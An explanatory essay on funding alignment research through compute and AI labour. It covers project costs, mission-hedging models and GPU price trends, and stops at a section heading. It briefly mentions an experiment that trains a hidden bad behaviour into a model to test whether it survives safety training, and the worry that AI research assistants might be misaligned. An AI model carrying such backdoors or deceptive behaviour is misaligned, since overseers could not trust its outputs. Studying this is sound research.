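# Buying compute and AI research labour for alignment: is safety money worth more when AI progress is fast?

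## What can a safety funder buy besides people's time?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. AI companies, universities, governments and charitable donors all pay for it. For most of the field's short history, donors funded research by paying salaries, so its pace depended on how quickly the field could find, train and supervise people. Some donors and researchers now argue that funders can avoid much of that delay by buying other things. They can buy compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and AI labour, which is research done by AI systems and paid for by usage.

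Proponents of the argument think the marginal value of money, or how much good one more dollar does given what others already spend, is higher in a fast-progress world, where AI capabilities rise much faster than the donor's central forecast. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, gave a version of this idea in a footnote to its *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical safety projects. It acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield anything usable, but said researchers could use AI assistants to automate some of it if capabilities keep advancing quickly.

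If the argument is right, it affects how donors invest as well as what they fund. Mission hedging means investing so that a donor is richer if the problem they care about turns out worse or money does more good. For AI, that might mean holding shares in AI companies or chipmakers, on the guess that fast progress would raise their price.

### What the work consists of

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, places the work on a spectrum from theoretical research, where people prove theorems and reason about how future systems might behave, to empirical research, where they run experiments on existing models and do a lot of programming. In one experiment on Open Philanthropy's list, a team trains a hidden bad behaviour into a model, applies the usual safety training, and checks whether the behaviour survives.

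More chips could speed up only part of a researcher's day. In *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, Scott Emmons described a typical day: papers in the morning, a meeting with collaborators, email, the weekly lab meeting, a few hours of coding, then administration.

### When hiring set the pace

*How to turn money into AI safety?*, a post from 2021, describes the older bottleneck well. It reports second-hand that donors had money they would happily spend on safety but could not place. The post argues that there was no shortage of talented people, but newcomers had to learn a subject that few universities taught and then produce work that would convince a stranger. It proposed two to five years inside a research organisation for this, but there were few such organisations and each took few people. Grantmakers had to pick out the useful proposals from many pointless ones by reading past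 work and asking experts, and this slow process pushed them towards low-risk grants.

More money could not speed up the field's growth much, because each new hire needed supervision from somebody the organisation already trusted. New organisations needed founders with a reputation, who came from existing organisations. This kind of growth is exponential at best, and the base was small. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people worked on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022. The 2021 post concluded that to have many researchers later, a field has to start growing early. A donor surprised by fast AI progress would not have time to grow the field this way.

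A commenter under the post was more pessimistic, arguing that nobody yet knew how to frame the alignment problem, so nobody could write the textbook for it, and that very large sums would mostly select for people who look good to funders. This objection may also apply to buying AI labour, since somebody still has to decide what the AI systems should work on.

The main shortage has since switched between people and money more than once. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, a later post based mostly on word of mouth, reported that grantmakers had gone from a surplus of money to a shortage within a month or two. By May 2026 the largest funders were again short of people rather than money. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, wrote in a hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions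 of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but that most of it was held up because very few people could vet projects. It expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from its main funding partner in 2026, and expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year. One commenter doubted the diagnosis and named five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that such groups might want other funders, might fall below Coefficient's bar at the margin, or might be waiting for staff to look at them.

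The 2021 post also said that organisations can spend faster on goods and services that are easy to check than on new hires. It judged that researchers were probably much better value than a bigger facilities budget, though this might change if demand for compute grew sharply. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had a grant category for such purchases, "research expenses", which covered model use, cloud computing and data from human workers. It expected to decide some of those grants faster than others. The category was part of a funding call worth roughly $40 million that also paid for salaries and new organisations.

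### Chips, tokens, open models and access

The simplest thing to buy is time on a chip. Cloud companies rent out GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, and charge by the GPU-hour, meaning one hour's use of one chip. The researcher gets a bare machine and can use it to train a model, alter it or look inside it. Small studies need little GPU time. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of how best to train a model to recognise unsafe prompts, used 109 GPU-hours on rented RTX 4090 gaming cards and cost $88.60, or about 81 cents an hour. The main experiment's training runs took 45 of those hours, and the rest went on pilots, follow-ups and setting up.

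Experiments cost more on larger models. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) used about 550 hours on A100 chips and 1,500 on A40s for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and said that larger ones would need "industrial-scale resources". *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) repeated each training run with five random seeds on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but could afford only one seed at 70 billion. A single run can't show whether an effect is real or due to chance, so extra money here buys more confidence in results on the models that most resemble the strong ones.

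The second thing a funder can buy is tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, by which AI companies meter and price the use of their models. Companies sell tokens by the million through an API, which lets a researcher's program send text to a model and get text back, and they usually charge more for output than for input. The buyer may be able to use a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, but doesn't get access to its parameters, which stay with the company.

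A safety researcher uses tokens in two ways, because the model can be the thing under study or a worker on the study. *Risky-Bench* (2026) is mostly the former. It tests how safely AI agents behave when they assist people in daily life, and the researchers ran each of seven agents through about 1,000 tasks. They estimated 100 million input and 50 million output tokens per agent, and a total bill of about $1,500. (The estimate is loose: the token counts and prices they list multiply out to about $2,400.)

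At the other extreme, the experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used at most about $200,000 of API spending, an estimate that mostly leaves out discounts for repeated text. They aimed to make simulated audits, which test a model for bad behaviour, look more like real use. For one of the two methods, generating the audits cost $10,000 and judging their realism cost $33,200, more than three times as much. The model under audit did the judging by comparing each test with transcripts of real deployment.

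AI labour can also take over the researcher's role. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and analyses results on an alignment problem with little human direction. A funder can buy the tokens and GPU-hours it needs to run.

Companies give some tokens away. Anthropic offers alignment researchers free credits, normally $1,000 worth (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026), and OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week, reviews them once a month and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants. The vetting problem of 2021 recurs even when each award is only $1,000, though anyone with the money can buy the tokens instead.

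The third purchase is time on rented chips to run a free open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The donor pays a chip owner by the GPU-hour, and the researcher generates as many tokens as the chips can produce. This gives the researcher more control than an API does. They can retrain the model, read its internal activity as it works, and return to the same version years later. Anthropic, by contrast, retires old models and revives them for outsiders only in special cases, offers no retraining through its own API, and holds researchers who deliberately provoke bad behaviour to its ordinary usage policy. But an open-weight model may not behave like the frontier models that worry people most.

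There is hardly a market for the fourth purchase, privileged access. Only an AI company can supply its unreleased models or time on its internal computing clusters, where a researcher might study the newest systems from the inside and at a scale that outsiders seldom reach. This access has no standard unit and is arranged by agreement. Anthropic, for example, keeps its non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and a researcher who wants an exemption from its usage policy needs a close collaborator on the staff to ask for it. A donor can pay the researcher, but that does not oblige the company to grant access.

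For its 2026 cohorts, the Anthropic Fellows programme offered a mentor from Anthropic's staff, a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for compute, though fellows still work mainly with open models and public APIs. Safety money used to go mostly to wages, but this programme's compute budget nearly matches its stipend, which comes to about $16,700 a month. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gave the same stipend for the cohort due to start in late September or October 2026.

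### One project's bill

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies honesty and gullibility in AI models that bargain with each other, and its compute appendix is detailed enough to show how the money was spent.

People first designed the game and decided what to measure. GPT-4.1 then wrote the bargaining scenarios, for about $50 in tokens. For each model under test, the team ran about 320 six-round bargains between two agents, which took nearly 4,000 calls to the model. GPT-5.2 judged every bargain. Running four commercial models and judging all the bargains cost roughly $1,000. The team ran a fifth model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, on its own server, so those calls added nothing to the API bill.

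To study what happens when training rewards a model for how it bargains, the researchers needed a model they could alter. Each training run used eight GH200 chips for up to a day, or up to 192 GPU-hours. Four chips generated bargains while the other four updated the model on the outcomes. Comparison runs and discarded debugging runs brought the total to about 3,000 GPU-hours. Testing the trained models took another 200 hours on older chips and a few hundred dollars of judging. Total API spending was around $2,000. The 3,000 GPU-hours would cost about $2,400 even at the 81 cents an hour charged for a gaming card, and a GH200 is a data-centre chip that rents for more.

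The appendix doesn't list human hours, so their cost has to be guessed. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough hiring test from Google DeepMind. A good research engineer should be able to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. At the Anthropic fellows' rate of about $96 an hour, 300 hours cost $29,000, and a new study surely takes longer than reproducing an old one. On that guess, people's time cost several times as much as the tokens and chips together. By contrast, the $200,000 study of realistic audits spent enough on tokens to pay one fellow's stipend for a year.

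An older, smaller grant gives better evidence of what compute changes. In 2024, $16,047 granted through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, bought compute for four scholars at MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, who wanted to scale up a promising method before a conference deadline. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Training normally lets every example adjust the whole network. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments depending on the data, so that a particular capability ends up in a known part of the network, where a developer could find it and perhaps remove it. In a progress report on Manifund, the team said the money was critical for one of the paper's tables of results and enabled further experiments on larger language models, which shaped their later work.

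That is a claim of additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the donor's money. It comes from a grateful grantee, but it is unusually specific. It concerns researchers who already had an idea but lacked the chips to test it.

### What the argument needs

The case for fast-progress worlds asks for more than this. A donor would have to be able to put large sums into compute and AI labour during a period of rapid change, and get useful alignment research out. For that, several things have to hold:

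1. Compute and AI labour stay affordable, even though fast progress would make everybody else want them too.
2. AI companies sell outside researchers access to models strong enough to matter, instead of keeping the best for their own staff.
3. AI systems are productive at alignment research. It is not enough for them to do well on crisp tasks, whose results people can check by clear criteria, if the work that matters consists of fuzzy tasks, which depend on judgement and over which experts may disagree.
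4. People can trust the results, including when the systems that produced them might themselves be misaligned.
5. The spending is additional. If AI companies would have run the same research on their own chips anyway, the donor has bought very little.

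## Why might a dollar be worth more when AI progress is fast?

The argument starts from the claim that capital has been hard to turn into skilled labour. Labour is people's mental and physical work, and capital is money and the things bought with it to produce other things, such as chips, software and data centres. A rich person with a hard problem has usually needed talented people to solve it, and such people are surprisingly hard to hire, even with a lot of money. It is hard to judge a skill you lack, few people have the rarest skills, and those who do often care more about what they work on than about the pay. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley to powered flight even though he had far more funding.

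AI systems that do research would remove much of this problem, because software is easy to copy. Once people know that one AI system does good alignment research, any funder with enough chips can run a thousand equally skilled copies without having to find, train or recruit each one. Funders can then buy research about as fast as they can buy chips, and the shortage of trusted supervisors that slowed the field's growth matters much less.

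The next premise is that a dollar buys more research as AI capabilities improve. A better model produces more research per GPU-hour, so a donor who still has money when that model arrives can buy more research with each dollar. Money spent on salaries doesn't gain value in the same way, although a researcher with better tools also gets more done.

Fast progress also leaves too little time to grow the field by training people, so AI labour might be the only large purchase that still pays off in time.

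The short deadline makes buying AI labour better than training people, but that doesn't yet show that a dollar is worth more in the fast world. An investor needs to compare the best purchase in the fast world with the best purchase in the slow one. Proponents therefore also need to argue that one more piece of alignment research is worth about as much in the fast world, or at least not so much less that it cancels the lower price. They have a reasonable case, since fast progress leaves fewer years of alignment work before dangerous systems arrive. But AI companies can run AI labour too, and may already have found whatever a donor would pay to find.

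The last premise is that some stock market investment does well when AI progress beats expectations, and that the donor can sell it and spend the proceeds while there is still something useful to buy.

### Having the money in the right world

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Brigitte Roth Tran (2016) built the first model of the investing part, in which a charitable endowment can buy shares in a firm whose business it opposes. Endowments typically ignore the conflict or sell the shares. Roth Tran argued that if the firm's returns rise along with the harm it does, the endowment may do better to buy more, because the money then arrives when the endowment most needs it. The term "mission hedging" comes from this paper. In the journal version, Roth Tran (2019) explained that the endowment uses firm-specific risks that an investor seeking only profit would normally diversify away.

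*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* extends the idea beyond harm to any investment whose returns move with the cost-effectiveness of future giving. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who recommended having "more money in worlds where money is relatively more valuable". Money can be more valuable because the problem is worse or because there is something better to buy. The argument about AI labour relies mostly on the second reason.

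A short formula captures this. Let R be what a dollar invested today grows into, and let λ be the marginal value of money at the time the donor spends it. Both depend on how the world turns out. The expected good from investing the dollar and then giving away the proceeds is

E[Rλ] = E[R] × E[λ] + Cov(R, λ)

E means the average over possible worlds, weighted by their probability. The covariance, Cov(R, λ), is positive if R tends to be above its average in the same worlds where λ is above its own. If R and λ are independent, the covariance is zero and the donor should look for the highest average return. If λ is higher in fast worlds, an asset that pays off in those worlds is worth more to the donor than its average return alone would suggest, and it is worth less if λ is lower there.

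*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (Hauke Hillebrandt, 2018) gives an example about climate change. A $1 million endowment faces two equally likely futures. With 1°C of warming, $1,000 buys 10 QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life), and with 4°C it buys 100. An ordinary diversified portfolio earns $50,000 in either future. Fossil fuel shares earn $10,000 in the mild future and $60,000 in the hot one, an average of $35,000. If the endowment spends its profits, the diversified portfolio buys 2,750 QALYs on average and the fossil fuel shares buy 3,050.

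In the formula, the fossil fuel shares' average profit times average cost-effectiveness is 35 × 55 = 1,925 QALYs, and the covariance adds 1,125. A hedge does more good on average than a portfolio unrelated to λ if its covariance with λ exceeds the average λ times the average return it gives up. In this example, the hedge gives up 15 × 55 = 825 QALYs to gain 1,125.

That improvement is 11% only because the example leaves the original million unspent. If the endowment spent everything, the gain would still be 300 QALYs, but the baseline would be 57,750, so the improvement would be about 0.5%. The example also assumes that cost-effectiveness rises tenfold, which is a lot.

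Hillebrandt listed ways the strategy could fail. The value of money might rise as a problem grows, then fall once it is too late to do anything. One commenter thought that finding an asset that reliably moves with cost-effectiveness, in either direction, might be most of the challenge. Others pointed out that a growing problem can also become harder to solve, or attract so much other funding that an extra donation matters less. The same worries apply to alignment research when AI progress is fast.

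### What λ consists of

For a donor who buys AI labour, the marginal value of money breaks down into parts that people can investigate separately:

λ = (q / p) × a × f × v

Here q is the research output from one unit of compute and p is the price of that unit, so q/p is research output per dollar. The variable a is the share of a project's required access that a donor can get, f is the share of the output that is sound, and v is the value of one more unit of sound research.

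The numbers in this table are invented to show how the parts interact.

| | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Research output per dollar (q/p) | 1 | 20 |
| Share of needed access obtainable (a) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of output that is sound (f) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Value of one more unit of sound research (v) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Marginal value of money (λ) | 0.8 | 0.75 |

A dollar might buy twenty times as much research when AI progress is fast, for example if output per unit of compute rose fortyfold while the price of compute doubled. In this example, the dollar would still do slightly less good than when progress is slow, because AI companies keep some of their best models to themselves, people have trouble checking so much work, and much of what the donor buys overlaps with what the companies are already doing.

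If nobody else is doing the research, v stays at 1 and λ in the fast world is 3.0 instead of 0.75. λ is the same in both worlds when v is about 0.27. So even if a donor is right about the twenty-fold gain, they could be wrong about whether money is worth more in the fast world.

The value of λ in the fast world can determine which investment is better. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, a diversified portfolio turns each dollar into $1.50 in both, and AI stocks turn it into $2 in the fast world and 80 cents in the slow one. If λ is 0.75 in the fast world, the diversified portfolio does better, producing 1.16 units of good against 1.07 for AI stocks. If λ is 3.0 and the returns are the same, AI stocks do better, producing 3.32 units against 2.85.

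Estimating each part separately and multiplying the averages is also risky. In the table, the averages across the two worlds are 10.5 for q/p, 0.75 for a, 0.55 for f and 0.625 for v. Their product is 2.7, but the true average of λ is 0.775. The product is too high because the parts don't vary independently. AI systems good enough to raise q twenty-fold are also good enough for AI companies to use on their own safety research, which lowers v.

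The formula overstates the value of research spending in one respect, because it counts unsound research as having zero value. A wrong result that persuades people a dangerous system is safe would do harm, and a few such results could outweigh the benefit of a lot of cheap, sound work.

In another respect, the formula makes the fast world look worse than it is, because donors don't have to buy AI labour. If λ is 0.75 for AI labour and 0.9 for human labour, a sensible donor pays people. The λ that matters for investing is the highest one available, so a new option can't by itself lower it.

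But λ could still be lower in the fast world than in the slow one. Fast progress can make the older options worse, for instance by leaving a three-year training programme without enough time to finish. AI labour also becomes available to everyone at once, and AI companies' use of it may lower the value of human research too. The lower bound on λ in the fast world is therefore the value of the older options in that world.

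### Testing the investment

Michael Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, used real data to try to work out whether donors should hedge against AI progress. He built on an earlier framework, *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, which adds to the standard economic model of portfolio choice the assumption that the value of money rises linearly with the thing the donor is worried about, in this case AI progress. Under this assumption, if AI progress is 10% further along than expected, a dollar does 10% more good.

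In Dickens's model, a donor sells a little of a suboptimal investment, such as a large holding in one company, and decides where to put the proceeds. They can either hedge with a basket of AI-related stocks or buy the portfolio with the best return for its risk, which the donor can enlarge with borrowed money.

Dickens gave the hedge an expected return of 7% a year, the same as the US stock market, and a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 25%. He tried two alternatives. The global market portfolio, a slice of the world's stocks and bonds, returns 5% with a volatility of 9%. A "factor portfolio", which picks investments by traits that have beaten the market, such as a low price or a recent rise, returns 9% with a volatility of 13%. He expected the factor portfolio to do better, but included the global one for sceptical readers.

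He then needed to know how far AI progress strays from its trend. How fast people expect it to go makes no difference in the model, because a hedge only helps with surprises. So a donor who already expects an intelligence explosion soon doesn't thereby have a reason to hedge. Dickens used three stand-ins for AI progress:

- Industry revenue across the US economy had a volatility of 17.6%, or 19.9% after subtracting the movement of the whole market. The data are plentiful but only loosely relevant.
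- Scores on machine-learning benchmarks from 1985 to 2019 gave 15.4%.
- Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus of when artificial general intelligence would arrive gave 8.9% across forecasters and 4.3% over time. These are closest to what a donor cares about, but there were very few data.

A perfect hedge would have a correlation of 1 with AI progress, but the measured correlations were well below that. Across industries, the average correlation between revenue and stock returns was 0.21, or 0.04 after removing the effect of the overall market. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark performance, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The semiconductor index had higher correlations with two measures based on the size of AI models, 0.33 and 0.52, but the S&P 500's correlation with the second measure was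 0.50. Dickens took 0.5 as an upper bound and guessed that 0.4 was more realistic.

Together, these estimates show why the hedge is weak. If AI stocks rise 10% more than expected, the predicted surprise in AI progress is 10% times the correlation between the two, times the volatility of progress, divided by the volatility of the stocks. This comes to 0.3% if the correlation is 0.2 and the volatility of progress is 4%, and to 4% if the correlation is 0.5 and the volatility is 20%. On the straight-line assumption, the value of a dollar rises by the same percentage.

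Against the factor portfolio, hedging lost even on optimistic estimates. Against the global market portfolio, it depended on how good a hedge the donor could find:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which hedging wins |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible value |

Borrowing explains most of the result. A donor willing to accept 30% volatility can borrow to enlarge the global market portfolio until it returns about 12% a year, against 7% for the hedge. The larger diversified portfolio may well earn more than the hedge even if AI progress is faster than expected.

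Dickens compared this with a bakery that has a 10% profit margin and whose only expense is wheat. If the price of wheat rises by 5%, the bakery loses about half its profit, so it has good reason to hedge. It can do so with wheat futures, which track that price very closely. When a donor's problem gets 5% worse, their money comes nowhere near doubling in value, and no asset tracks AI progress as closely as futures track wheat.

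The result changes for the many donors who can't or won't borrow. Dickens thought that investors with strict borrowing limits should probably hedge with their next dollar, because without borrowing, a diversified portfolio doesn't return much more than the hedge. This is a big exception for an argument addressed to charities, although he believed wealthy donors could usually get around such limits, for example through funds that borrow on their behalf.

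He put 70% on the view that AI safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar, and 60% on the view that they should not hold extra AI stocks for any reason. The second figure is lower because a donor may also buy AI stocks in the belief that other investors underestimate AI, and that reason applies whether or not money does more good when AI progress is fast. With a volatility of progress of 10% and a correlation of 0.2, AI stocks would have to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the global market portfolio, but by ten points to look better than the factor portfolio.

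These estimates are old, with revenue data ending in 2013 and semiconductor comparisons in 2021. Dickens noted that AI was then a small part of what a company like Google did. AI stocks may follow AI progress more closely now, but they may also be more expensive. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, starts from the extraordinary valuations of AI stocks and models investors who buy them as protection against an AI "singularity" that displaces their own consumption. If many people want this protection, they bid up its price, and a donor who buys it should expect a lower return. An investment bank could in principle sell an "AI progress swap" that pays out when progress speeds up, but Dickens had already rejected this hedge because he found that even a modest negative return would outweigh its better correlation with AI progress.

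Another concern is that buying AI shares may help AI companies grow. Hillebrandt argued that in a large stock market, another investor would have bought the shares anyway. Dickens was less sure and counted the concern among the objections that could defeat the whole idea of hedging AI.

### Does λ rise in a straight line?

Dickens called his assumption about the value of money a weak point and said he had basically made it up. That assumption matters more here than the stock market data. If λ is proportional to AI progress, a 20% surprise in progress changes λ by 20%. Proponents of buying AI labour are thinking of a much larger change, closer to the jump from 0.8 to 3.0 in the invented example. Dickens wrote that some other assumption could probably make hedging look much better, but that he didn't know of one. A sudden ability to buy good research by the GPU-hour could be one, provided that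 v doesn't fall much.

He considered a case in which alignment needs a fixed but unknown amount of research. If researchers finish that amount before transformative AI arrives (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), things go well, and otherwise they go badly. Extra research then matters only if the total is likely to end up close to the amount needed. A donor's money makes no difference if the field will finish comfortably without it or has no hope of finishing.

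Fast progress can push λ either way in this picture. Suppose the estimate of the threshold is a bell curve centred on 100 units of research, with a standard deviation of 20. If the field would produce 160 units in a slow world and 110 in a fast one, an extra unit is about 80 times as likely to be decisive in the fast world. If it would produce 130 in the slow world and 60 in the fast one, an extra unit is less than half as likely to be decisive in the fast world, because the field is too far below the threshold. In that case the donor should want more money in slow worlds, which is the opposite of a hedge.

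Dickens preferred to think of research as drawing ideas from an urn. Any idea might be the one that solves the problem, and researchers draw the most promising ones first. Drawing an idea now adds little if there is a long time to go, because somebody else would probably have drawn it later, but if time is short, nobody else may get to it. The extra value of a draw is roughly inversely proportional to the time left, so halving the time roughly doubles the value. This brought him back to the straight line. He added that a more exact version, with a limited number of ideas in the urn, would make hedging look worse.

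AI labour complicates the urn model because the value of one more idea depends on how many are drawn before the deadline, and that depends on the speed of drawing as well as the time left. If fast progress halves the time but AI systems draw ideas twenty times as fast, ten times as many ideas are drawn, and one more is worth less. Money would be especially valuable in this case only if most of the extra speed came from donors' funding rather than from research that companies would do anyway.

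Dickens also tried a version in which a donor's wealth keeps compounding until transformative AI arrives, at an uncertain date. He found no reasonable inputs for which hedging beat ordinary investing at the margin, and he thought this version might be more accurate.

An exchange in the comments under Hillebrandt's post shows how much the benefit of hedging depends on how much more useful money is when AI timelines are short. One commenter made a quick spreadsheet in which, if timelines are short, AI stocks return 20% a year and money is 10 times as useful. The benefit of hedging was equivalent to an extra 2% a year. A second commenter extended the model to find the best mix of investments and, with inputs they called fairly arbitrary, got 8.2% in AI stocks and the rest in the global market. The second commenter also objected that AI stocks are poorly diversified and that large swings reduce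 compound growth. If AI stocks swing twice as much as the market, with the same average yearly return, the compound return falls from 5% to about 1.6%. With that correction, the benefit of hedging became a loss of 1.1% a year. The second commenter then suggested that money might be 100 times as useful with short timelines, which turned the loss into a gain of 24% a year.

The 24% figure is hard to take literally. If AI stocks earn 20% in the short-timelines world and the market earns its usual 5%, the advantage can't average more than 15 points, however much weight that world gets. The second commenter was only about 60% confident in the calculation. A larger multiplier still clearly favours the hedge, but neither commenter had evidence for a multiplier of 10 or 100. In the invented example with AI labour, the corresponding multiplier was 0.94 if companies did most of the research, and 3.75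 if nobody else was doing it.

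## What happens to the price of compute and AI labour when progress is fast?

In the hypothetical fast world, output per unit of compute rose fortyfold while the price of compute doubled. Real prices could be better or worse for a donor, and people who disagree about "the price of AI" are often talking about different prices.

| Price | What the buyer gets | What mostly moves it |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU-hour | One hour of one chip | Demand for chips, and how fast suppliers can add them |
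| A token from the best model | Text from whichever model is strongest at the time | Chip rents, the size of the model, the company's profit margin |
| A fixed level of capability | A given test score, from the cheapest model that reaches it | Better methods, better hardware, competition |
| A completed research task | One usable result | Tokens per attempt, the success rate, the cost of checking |

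The prices of compute and AI labour can move in opposite directions. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported that GPU rents had risen by 20–70% in a year while the cost per token fell. It also reported that startups' monthly computing bills rose because they used so many more tokens. S&P Global Energy has started publishing separate daily price assessments for compute per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

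### Why better models can raise rents

When a better model comes out, the same chip can do more valuable work in an hour, so the companies running that model can afford to pay more to rent it. They bid against each other for a stock of chips that grows slowly, so everyone else who rents chips has to pay more too.

Suppliers can't respond quickly because they need memory chips, electricity and buildings as well as processors. 451 Research estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to house the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, attributes the sharp swings in compute prices to how long it takes to add capacity.

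A small model helps to show when this hurts a donor. Suppose there are K GPU-hours for rent this month and each one does g units of work. At a price of c per unit, buyers want A × c^(−e) units. The number e is the elasticity of demand: if e is 2, a 1% price cut makes buyers want about 2% more work. The price settles where buyers want exactly as much work as the chips can do:

c = (A / gK)^(1/e)

The rent for a GPU-hour is then g × c. This table shows what happens if K stays the same.

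| Change | Rent per GPU-hour | Price per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| Work per GPU-hour doubles, e = 2 | up 41% | down 29% |
| Work per GPU-hour doubles, e = 0.5 | down 50% | down 75% |
| Work per GPU-hour doubles and buyers want three times as much work at any given price, e = 2 | up 145% | up 22% |

A better model by itself always makes work cheaper here, even if rents go up. Work gets more expensive only if A grows faster than gK, meaning buyers find new uses for AI faster than the chips' total output grows. This could well happen when AI progress is fast, since better models can do jobs that nobody would have given to the old ones.

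The model treats all work as the same product, which leaves out important differences between kinds of work. Suppose a new AI system is twice as good at writing business software but only 20% better at alignment research. Business customers will largely set the rent, and the donor will have to pay it for a 20% gain.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented rental price is for Nvidia's H100, an older data-centre chip that is still widely used. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of a one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a 38% rise in five months.

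Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as cloud companies installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do much more computation per dollar. This is decent evidence for the bidding mechanism, because the H100 became more valuable even as it aged and faced better competitors.

SemiAnalysis attributed the rise mainly to demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter, largely because of its Claude models and coding tool. Open-weight models became more popular, and AI companies raised money and spent it on chips. Image and video generators used huge numbers of tokens, as did groups of AI agents working together on long tasks. The firm guessed that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, in which case rents could rise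 a lot before customers cut back.

But supply got worse at the same time. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach roughly four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new installations. It's hard to say how much of the 38% came from better models and how much from expensive memory, though AI demand presumably caused part of the memory shortage.

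When demand is insensitive to price, a small shift in demand can change the price a lot. If e were 0.5 and supply stayed fixed, an 18% increase in the work that buyers wanted at a given price would raise rents by 38%. So the winter's jump in rents could have happened without an enormous change in what AI systems could do.

The connection between AI progress and rents looks weaker over a longer price history. The figures below come from the price tables in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The one-year column shows the middle half of the prices the firm found. "On demand" means renting by the hour with no long commitment.

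| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | no figure | no figure |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out | no figure |

Between early 2023 and October 2025, the midpoint of the one-year H100 rental price fell by about 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70. AI models improved a lot in those years, but the supply of chips evidently grew fast enough to outweigh the extra demand. Even after prices jumped in the next five months, renting an H100 cost less in March 2026 than it had three years before. Fast progress can raise rents, but a donor shouldn't assume from those five months that it always will.

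Prices stayed high through most of 2026. The same Al Bayan article gave on-demand prices around the start of October of $2.77 for an H100, according to the data company Silicon Data, and $5.86 for the newer B200. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives the clearest later comparison because it uses one index for one chip. Renting a B300, a later Blackwell chip, cost $4.55 in late November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. The price then fell 7% to $7.19 in late November 2026, still 58% higher than a year earlier.

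The price fell because the US government had tightened its export rules, not because AI progress had weakened. Data centres in Asia that had planned to rent chips to Chinese companies suddenly needed other customers. Ronit Jain, whose startup Liquid Compute publishes the index, said they were trying to sell the capacity to American buyers. A donor who waits for fast AI progress before buying compute would face price changes caused by political surprises like this one as well as by AI progress.

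### Why the price trackers disagree

Reported H100 rents in early 2024 included $8 in the Al Bayan article, $5.78 in the SemiAnalysis composite, and $2.50 to $3.10 for a one-year contract. These prices aren't directly comparable, because someone who needs a chip immediately for one day usually pays a much higher rate than someone who commits to a year.

Advertised prices may also differ from what buyers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised rate across 36 listings in mid-October 2026 was $3.53 an hour, 29% higher than the $2.74 in an index of actual transactions with neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs).

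Advertised prices can also be slow to change. Cloud companies tend to leave the on-demand price alone for months and let the share of chips in use rise or fall. This probably explains why the composite index barely moved, from $2.84 to $2.80, over the same five months that the one-year price rose 38%. The composite gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies and smooths out sudden movements, so a donor who watched only that index would have missed the shortage.

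The one-year figure also comes from a source with a commercial interest. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, but it also arranges some rentals itself and sells its fuller data to investors. Liquid Compute is trying to open an exchange for compute. Both firms know the market well, but they benefit if people think compute prices are important and unpredictable.

### Cheaper work from more expensive chips

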